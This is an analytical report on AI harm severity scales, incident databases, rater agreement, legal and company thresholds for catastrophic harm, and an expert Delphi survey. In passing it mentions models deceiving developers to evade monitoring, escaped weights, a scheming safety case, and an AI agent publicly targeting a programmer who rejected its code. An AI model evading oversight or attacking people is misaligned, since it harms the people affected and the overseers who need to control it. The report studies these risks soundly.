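| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover | Data of more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

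Mylius set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change left a gap in their version, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

The labels can mislead readers who don't know how each level is defined. A crash that leaves someone paralyzed is rated "minor" as long as nobody dies. The levels also differ greatly in range. The largest death toll at level 4 is about 10,000 times the smallest, while the largest loss in each of the middle financial levels is 100 times the smallest.

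The scale is worse at comparisons between categories. Stealing $2 million with a cloned voice causes a level 3 financial loss, and killing 60 people in an attack causes level 3 physical harm. Mylius says the scale measures severity only within each category: "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". That is a fair defense of the scale, but it means readers cannot tell from the tracker alone which of the two events was worse.

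### One incident, line by line

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airplanes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Hoffmann and Frase list the crashes among the most public incidents in which an algorithmic system has played a part. Applying the anchors by hand gives roughly these levels:

| Category | What happened | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 346 deaths | 4 |
| Infrastructure damage | None from the crashes themselves | 1 |
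| Property damage | Two airliners destroyed | 3 or 4, depending on how the rater values the aircraft |
| Financial loss | Regulators grounded the model worldwide, which cost billions of dollars | At least 4, if indirect losses count |
| Environmental damage | No lasting damage on the scale of an ecosystem | 1 |
| Malicious content | None | 1 |
| Differential treatment | None | 1 |
| Human and civil rights | None | 1 |
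| Democratic norms | None | 1 |
| Privacy | None | 1 |

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* includes an extract from the tracker's data. One entry, almost certainly the same case, is an unnamed 2018 system failure that harmed airplane passengers and crew. The model rated it 4 for direct physical harm, 1 for direct malicious content and 1 for inferred privacy harm. These scores match the table.

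Even in a case this well documented, two of the ten lines depend on the rater's judgment about what an aircraft is worth and which financial losses after the crash to count. The original categories also did not cover the grief of the victims' families, which would now fall under psychological harm.

The tracker has no total score, and averaging the levels would be a bad substitute. The ten ratings for the two plane crashes average 1.8 or 1.9. An incident that killed nobody but caused level 2 harm in every category would average 2.0 and rank above the crashes.

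### Most ratings are at the bottom

The most recent detailed figures come from an export of June 10, 2026, which the Lorenz zonoid paper analyzes. It contains 1,498 incidents, each with three ratings in each of ten categories, for a total of 44,940 ratings. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are at level 1 and 10 are at level 5.

The 1,166 incidents rated "Negligible" for financial loss include those with no reported loss at all, such as a deepfake that humiliates a politician without costing anyone money. The 10 incidents in the top category are also worth checking, because it would be surprising if ten separate AI incidents had each directly cost someone more than $10 billion.

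The paper does not print the full distribution for the other categories, but readers can calculate each category's average direct rating from the summary scores. Malicious content has the highest average, at about 1.65, followed by civil rights at 1.40 and privacy at 1.37. Physical harm averages 1.14, and environmental damage almost exactly 1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, an earlier version of the tracker's results, includes only one incident rated above level 1 for direct environmental damage.

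These averages reflect how often each harm appears in the database more than how severe it can be. Few AI incidents injure anyone, so physical harm has a low average even though the worst cases killed hundreds. Malicious content has a high average because the database contains so many deepfakes.

The level also hides large differences between victims. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists an Ontario woman who lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast, and an Ontario senior targeted in a scam of nearly $1 million that used a deepfake of Canadian prime minister Mark Carney. Both losses are "minor" on the financial anchors, though either would be a serious loss for most people.

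### How well two experts agreed

A severity rating is useful only if another careful reader would give a similar one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot test of this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated the severity of each in the ten original categories, producing 100 pairs of ratings. They followed the same instructions as the language model and could not use outside knowledge. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, which falls in the range conventionally called "fair" (0.21 to 0.40), the second-lowest band above zero.

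Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce. It squares the gap between their ratings, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. The formula is

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed ÷ average squared gap expected by chance).

Suppose two raters score ten incidents, and each gives eight of them level 1 and two of them level 3:

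| | Rater B gives 1 | Rater B gives 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A gives 1 | 7 incidents | 1 incident |
| Rater A gives 3 | 1 incident | 1 incident |

The two raters disagree on two of the ten incidents, each time by two levels. Each disagreement has a squared gap of 4, so the average over all ten incidents is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Randomly shuffling one rater's scores would pair a 1 with a 3 in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), for an average squared gap of 0.32 × 4 = 1.28. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.28 = 0.375.

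The raters in this example gave identical scores to eight incidents out of ten and still reached only "fair" agreement. Most of their matches were at level 1, where chance alone would produce many matches. They agreed much less about the more severe harms. Of the three incidents that at least one of them put at level 3, only one got that rating from both. Most of the ratings in the tracker's data are also at the bottom of the scale. A kappa of 0.31 means that the experts' squared disagreement was 69% of what random shuffling would have produced, not that they agreed on 31% of the ratings.

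This also helps to explain why an earlier check seemed more reassuring. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the original reports were thin or inconsistent. Kappa could still be low if the errors were concentrated among the more serious cases, but nobody has shown that they are. Mylius found more errors in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers.

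The pilot is too small to support firm conclusions. Its 100 pairs of ratings come from only two people and ten incidents, and a reviewer who misunderstands one incident may get several categories wrong at once. The pilot also did not cover the three newer categories.

### The language model against the experts

After rating independently, the two reviewers discussed their differences and reached a consensus, which the team then compared with ratings from eight language models. On severity, several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had initially agreed with each other (0.31). The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that automated classification is about as accurate as human review and a workable way to expand the tracker.

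That conclusion is reasonable but easy to overrate, because matching two reviewers who often disagree is a low standard. The comparison also somewhat favors the models. A consensus reached after discussion probably contains fewer mistakes than either reviewer's first attempt, so it is easier to agree with.

The models did much worse at sorting incidents into the risk classes of the EU AI Act. Half of them agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After the team added five clarifications to the instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the human level. However, the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. In future, it plans to set aside some human-rated incidents to use only for testing.

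Models also differ in consistency. Opus 4.6 gave the same classification in 94% of repeated runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 69%. Consistency is useful for spotting trends, but a consistent model can still repeat the same mistake.

The tracker's developers reply that some disagreement between reviewers is normal, and attribute it to differences in experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgment. They call the tracker a proof of concept and its patterns "indicative". They plan to run a study with more incidents and reviewers, and then to reclassify the whole database with a better model.

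They also argue that human review would be too slow, and the available figures support this. CSET needed a year to annotate about 100 incidents by hand, with two annotators for each, while the database grew by 148 incidents in the three months from May to July 2026. Even so, having a person check the few incidents rated at levels 4 and 5 seems feasible, and people are most likely to quote those ratings.

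### What reaches the database

Even if every rating were correct, the tracker would cover only the incidents that someone reported. Reporting is voluntary, and Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of the reports in March 2023 were in English. They expected the database to miss incidents in non-English-speaking countries and to overrepresent newsworthy ones. A fatal self-driving car crash gets news coverage almost anywhere, while a welfare office that wrongly rejects a few dozen applications may get none.

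The editors' interests also shape the record. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched back through the local press. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents listed under political influence operations in the May to July 2026 batch concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The database also adds some incidents years late, such as a 2021 wrongful arrest added in 2026, so the totals for past years keep changing.

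Trends in the tracker's counts are hard to interpret. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, the number of reported incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* points out that raw counts mix how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. If twice as many people use chatbots and journalists cover twice as large a share of the incidents, the count quadruples while the risk to each user stays the same. The tracker has no measure of use, so it can't correct for changes in use.

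The tracker is also weak on near misses, because an incident that caused no actual harm belongs at the lowest level for direct harm, however bad it could have been. Most of the 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests probably belong there.

### Harm that builds up

The tracker rates incidents one at a time, and its makers acknowledge that it therefore misses diffuse harms such as job losses from automation. It would also miss the combined harm of invented references, since each one alone would rate as negligible.

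Grouping small events together does not fully solve the problem. Gomez and colleagues tried it with Grok's mass production of deepfakes and with psychological harm from chatbots. For the second case, they used OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They thought the overall deepfake pattern deserved a 4 or 5, but under the written anchors neither case scored above 3 in any category. Both reached 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining those scores.

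The tracker's new category for psychological harm fills one of these gaps, but the tracker still cannot record half a million separate conversations as an incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. For chatbots, an unusual rise in the number of users in distress would trigger the alarm. Companies would have to agree on definitions and publish figures continuously, but so far they have published them only occasionally.

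Gomez and colleagues also criticize severity scales for not accounting for who is harmed. A chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to most other users, but both count the same under the anchors.

### Statistics that try to use only the order

Since the distances between levels are unknown, Vei and colleagues developed a score called AIH to compare harms without them. They tested it on the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents, and found that political and physical harms ranked highest. The ranking stayed stable when they added errors to the ratings.

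AIH is related to the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. It is the area under the curve formed by ordering the incidents in one category from the lowest rating to the highest. The area is larger when more incidents have high ratings. Calculating it doesn't require deciding how many dollars or deaths each level represents, which is the most arbitrary step in comparing harms.

But AIH still depends on the distances between levels. The tracker's export has six possible ratings, because some entries are 0, so the area equals (average rating + 0.5) ÷ 6. Ranking categories by AIH therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average rating, which treats every step between levels as equal. Moving one incident from level 1 to level 2 raises the score as much as moving another from level 4 to level 5, where the difference could be a million deaths.

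The Lorenz zonoid paper, which shares two authors with the work on AIH, combines the direct, indirect and inferred ratings instead of scoring them separately. A Lorenz zonoid extends the inequality curve to several dimensions. The paper counts how many incidents fall on each of the five levels and calculates how unevenly they are spread. On its main index, the relative distance-Gini, the order of the categories is almost the reverse of the AIH order:

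| Category | AIH, direct harm | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Financial loss | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Physical harm | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Environmental damage | 0.250 | 0.461 |

Environmental damage ranks first on the second index because almost all incidents are rated level 1 for it. The index would be 0.462 if every incident were at level 1 in all three ratings, and also if every incident were at level 5, because the formula measures only how tightly the incidents cluster, not at which level. According to the paper, a high value does not indicate greater severity, but the top categories may deserve closer attention when people set priorities. For environmental damage, the value is high mostly because the database contains hardly any such damage.

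A simpler method uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For each category, calculate the share of incidents at or above each level. If one category has a larger share at level 2 and above, at level 3 and above, and so on to the top, its ratings are higher however far apart the levels are. If each category has the larger share at some levels, for instance because one has more moderate harms and the other more extreme ones, the order alone can't show which is worse, and someone has to decide how much worse the extreme cases are.

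## Legal and company thresholds for serious and catastrophic harm

Laws and company safety policies mostly set a single threshold for harm rather than deciding how much worse one level of harm is than another. Duties such as reporting an event or holding back a product apply only above that threshold. Some thresholds are set at one death and others at several thousand.

### California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

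The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, the term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

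A large toll is not enough by itself. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. Gluck adds in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that a fall in share value does not count as lost property.

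Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
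- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or unauthorized access or changes to them, if this results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

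Some events are therefore reportable even when they harm far fewer than 50 people. A theft of weights or a loss of control is reportable if it leads to a single injury, and deception is reportable even if it hurts nobody.

During drafting, legislators lowered the number of victims needed to meet the threshold. An earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Another Assembly analysis lists late amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

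### New York

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report events such as stolen weights, unauthorized use of a model or a critical failure of its controls. Developers had to report these events even if no one was harmed, as long as there was demonstrable evidence that the events had made critical harm more likely. The bill also banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

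Governor Kathy Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and negotiated changes. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

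The final text, bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's four kinds of incident and its definition of catastrophic risk, including the threshold of more than 50 people. It keeps the 72-hour deadline but drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final version is weaker in several ways than the earlier one, even though it lowers the threshold from 100 people to 50.

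### The European Union

The EU AI Act has one line for events that have happened and another for risks. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
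- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death meets this definition, as it does the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident.

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. This duty starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The law firm Freshfields says that makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty under Article 55. They must report "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

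The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) specifies the deadlines for companies that choose to sign it. Each deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
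| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company must report a severely disrupted power grid eight days sooner than a death, so these deadlines are not ordered by severity. They presumably reflect how much a quick response can still help.

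The Act defines "systemic risk" without a numerical threshold. The risk must come from capabilities at least as strong as those of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The impact can come from the model's wide reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Large-scale political manipulation can be a systemic risk even if it kills no one, but it would be very unlikely to meet the Californian definition.

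### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for deciding which model capabilities need special safeguards, sets a much higher threshold. The April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability needs those safeguards only if the danger is also plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

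In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. This policy also refers to "severe harm", but here the term includes risks of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages". "Severe harm" can thus mean 51 deaths in the new policy and thousands in the older one. The company notes that the older policy may define catastrophic risk differently, and in its announcement OpenAI (2026) calls that policy "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

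OpenAI sorts models into tiers by testing what they can do, because nobody can count deaths before a model is released. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the middle of three tiers when it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the top tier if it can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or can produce a biological threat without human intervention. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as if it had. The tiers don't include a number of deaths, so someone still has to judge how many people a given capability could kill.

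Google DeepMind has declined to set a figure for severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The review quotes DeepMind's description of severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and its view that deciding which harms are severe is "the purview of society".

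A company may reasonably not want to set the definition for everyone else, but the reviewers object that society has not agreed on one, and that outsiders cannot check a safety claim unless they know which harms it covers. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

### How far apart the lines are

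| Source of the line | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 1 death or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm to property", no figure |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, legal policy of May 2026 | Severe harm | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, version of June 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
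| OpenAI, own policy of April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm | No figure | No figure |

Even the highest of these figures is far below the 1 million deaths at which the top level of the experts' scale begins.

The thresholds also differ in the amount of financial damage they equate with each victim. California's two figures imply about $20 million per victim ($1 billion ÷ 50). OpenAI's policy implies something like $100 million (for example, $200 billion ÷ 2,000), and the experts' scale implies $100,000. These figures were probably never meant to put a price on a life. Even so, a purely financial disaster has to be much larger, relative to a deadly one, to reach OpenAI's threshold than to reach the top of the experts' scale.

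### One attack under every rule

The attack that kills 60 people exceeds California's casualty threshold, but whether the law applies depends on the weapon. Suppose a frontier model gave the attacker expert help he could not have found elsewhere, nobody else was seriously hurt, and the damage stayed well under $1 billion. The table compares an ordinary bomb with a chemical weapon.

| Rule | Ordinary bomb | Chemical weapon |
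|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report, because the model did not help with a listed weapon, act on its own or evade control | Report within 15 days |
| RAISE Act from 2027 | No report, for the same reason | Report within 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, version of June 2025 | Below critical harm, with a report only if the misuse showed that critical harm had become more likely | Below critical harm, but probably a report on those grounds |
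| EU code | Report within 10 days | Report within 10 days |
| OpenAI, legal policy | Enough deaths, but outside the four risk categories that the policy covers | Severe harm |
| OpenAI, own policy | Far below severe harm | Far below severe harm, though OpenAI tracks chemical capabilities because they could kill many more |
| Google DeepMind | No line to apply | No line to apply |

California's definition covers only the kinds of severe harm that legislators expect the most advanced models to make more likely. It therefore treats deaths from a chemical weapon differently from deaths from a bomb, even though they are equally severe.

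Neither California law nor the EU code requires a company to report a planned attack if police catch the attacker the day before. The code requires data on near misses only as background when a company reports an actual incident.

### Why the lines differ

Much of the difference between these thresholds comes from their purposes. The European Commission wants reports under Article 73 to reveal risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. Reports of small incidents help with this, because a fault that kills one person today may kill many later. California's legislators wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". OpenAI uses its threshold to decide which capabilities justify costly safeguards or even halting a release.

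The number of companies each law covers also matters. Article 73 can apply to any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, so a threshold of one death could produce a great many reports. SB 53 applies to a small number of developers, so a lower threshold would probably not have given California's Office of Emergency Services more reports than it could handle. The volume of reports is therefore a weak reason for setting SB 53's threshold so high.

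California's rule counts only the harm from a single incident. If two attackers used the same chatbot to build chemical weapons and each killed 40 people, neither attack would meet the threshold, despite a total of 80 deaths. The $2 million voice-cloning fraud could happen 500 times without counting as a $1 billion loss. The EU code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, but only if each one is serious on its own.

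Some thresholds apply to actual harm and others to possible harm. A threshold for possible harm also has to specify how likely the harm must be, but the laws give no figures for this. The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but does not specify what probability is too high. California's threshold of 50 people is precise about severity, but its standard for likelihood is only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". One company might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths material and another might not, and the wording does not settle which is right.

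### Should the line be high?

Supporters of a high threshold want attention to go to the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Assessing a risk properly takes expert time, so a safety team that has to study every possible harm may study the largest ones badly. A numerical threshold is also easier to apply than a phrase like "serious harm". Even critics such as Gomez and colleagues grant that California's figures provide clear trigger points, whereas the EU definition refers to serious harm to health with no method for measuring it.

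Other laws may still cover harms too small to meet one law's high threshold. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states are considering separate rules for companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

Critics reply that nobody examines the harms below these thresholds. Gomez and colleagues describe a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. Such a breach would fall short of both Californian figures. They argue that the choice of threshold determines which harms institutions pay attention to, and that it favors harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, over harms that are diffuse or fall mainly on marginalized groups. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety argument similarly complain that the company never justifies leaving out less severe harm.

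Those reviewers also warn that ordinary unreliability could cause a disaster. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. If a frontier model had written such an update and an engineer had approved it, the losses could have passed $1 billion. California's definition would still not cover the event, because the model would not have built a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. The definition's list of routes to harm can therefore exclude a very large harm as well as many small ones.

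EU rules on computer failures at financial firms, known as DORA, use several moderate thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above €100,000. AI laws could use similar thresholds for measurable harms.

Both sides have a point, because how high a threshold should be depends on what it triggers. Delaying a product or running months of tests is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve those measures for very severe risks. A lower threshold suits reporting, because a short report takes little work and regulators can learn from small events. SB 53 partly takes this approach, since one injury is enough to make a loss of control reportable.

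### Escalating before harm

The procedure that Gomez and colleagues designed for calling an international response can raise the alarm before anyone has confirmed any harm. It reflects the state of the law in April 2026. Officials work through eight criteria:

1. **Cause:** Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. **Scope:** Do existing rules exclude this field, as they often do for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
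4. **Pattern:** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. **Harm:** Does it belong to a recognized category and reach at least level 4, "severe", on the five-level scale?
6. **Spread:** Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility:** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

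The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". The procedure escalates a severe incident that spreads across borders, and it immediately escalates any event that meets the third criterion, whatever the harm so far. A chemical attack planned with a model's help would therefore be an international matter even if the police stopped it. The bombing that killed 60 people would not qualify on severity, because 60 deaths is only level 3.

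This approach is modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report certain diseases, including smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues argue that such early triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organization can see both the danger and its consequences. A developer may notice that a user has obtained help with a weapon but never learn what happened next, so a law that requires a report only after a confirmed death may bring the warning too late.

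They count California's clause on deceptive models as the only current trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. The EU code arguably has another, since its signatories must report the theft or escape of model weights within five days even if nobody has been physically harmed.

In a test on ten real cases, the procedure escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The escalated cases included a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude against critical infrastructure in several countries. One alert concerned an AI agent that publicly targeted a volunteer programmer for rejecting its code.

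The test is less convincing than these results suggest. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the cases and made the judgments themselves, and they had no independent list of which cases deserved escalation. Two of the five escalated cases, the deepfake and the chatbot, reach only level 3 under the written anchors.

One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The authorities stopped it, but it failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. This may often happen with foiled attacks, where investigators have had little time to establish what a chatbot contributed. The comparison with smallpox is weak because a laboratory test can confirm a case, whereas specialists may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was real help with a weapon or merely textbook chemistry.

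Developers are usually the first to see such an answer. Gomez and colleagues favor mandatory reporting because, they argue, developers also have the least incentive to report it. The public would still learn little from the reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

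## The 2025 Delphi study: 272 experts rate 24 AI risks

Incident records cover harm that has already happened, and legal thresholds mostly set how large a harm must be, not how likely. Ranking future harms requires estimates of their likelihood. Most AI risks have no statistics, so these estimates have to come from experts. Earlier surveys mostly asked experts about AI as a whole, while Saeri and colleagues asked them about 24 separate risks, from unfair discrimination to AI-assisted weapons.

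### How the survey worked

The study used the Delphi method, in which organizers question a group of experts several times without bringing them together. Each expert answers separately and gives reasons. The organizers then show everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts can revise their own answers. Anonymity gives them less reason to defer to a famous colleague. Repeating the questions also lets experts who misread one correct their answer, so the disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

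The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Before revising their severity ratings, the experts could see charts of the group's answers, the written comments, and AI-generated summaries of those comments. The later questionnaires were pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

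To qualify, an expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The participants came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies that develop the most advanced AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

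The list of risks came from an existing taxonomy, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked the experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. The experts divided 100 points among the five levels of a scale adapted from the one in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance of harm at that level. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the expert had to use the highest level that any of them reached.

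Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because it was short enough for experts to judge from current trends and long enough for AI to change substantially. The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices without adding safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks.

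### What the experts predicted

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | What it covers | Experts in the field | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
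| Competitive dynamics | A race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to build weapons or malware, or to cause mass harm | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | AI that concentrates power and wealth in a few hands | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
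| False information | AI that unintentionally produces or spreads false claims | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

On this scale, a catastrophe means more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10%. With mitigations, five risks remained above 10%: the three at 11% or 12% in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

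The percentages are averages of the experts' probability estimates. They are not the share of experts who expect a catastrophe, although the headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) says that "One In Five Think" AI could develop dangerous capabilities. An average of 21.5% could mean nearly everyone said about 20%, or that half said 3% and the other half 40%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

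The 95% intervals show roughly how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They don't show this disagreement, and they leave out the possibility that the experts as a group are wrong. The intervals for the top four risks overlap heavily, so the order of those risks could easily have been different.

Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it had been high. For misalignment, for example, it fell by 8 percentage points, to 9%. This could mean that experts consider such risks easier to reduce, or that they know of safeguards already in development. It could also be that a risk that starts at 21% simply has more room to fall than one that starts at 11%. The study can't separate these explanations.

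The experts also rated who is most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among 14 economic sectors, they rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. They agreed far more often about extreme vulnerability than about moderate vulnerability. Where the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings met the study's standard for consensus, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

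### What the average hides

"Mean severity" is a misleading name for the scores between 3.44 and 3.49, because they also depend on how likely each severity level is. They are closer to expected harm, but they average the level numbers instead of the deaths or dollars that the levels represent.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, explains the calculation with an imaginary risk. Experts give it a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results gives the score:

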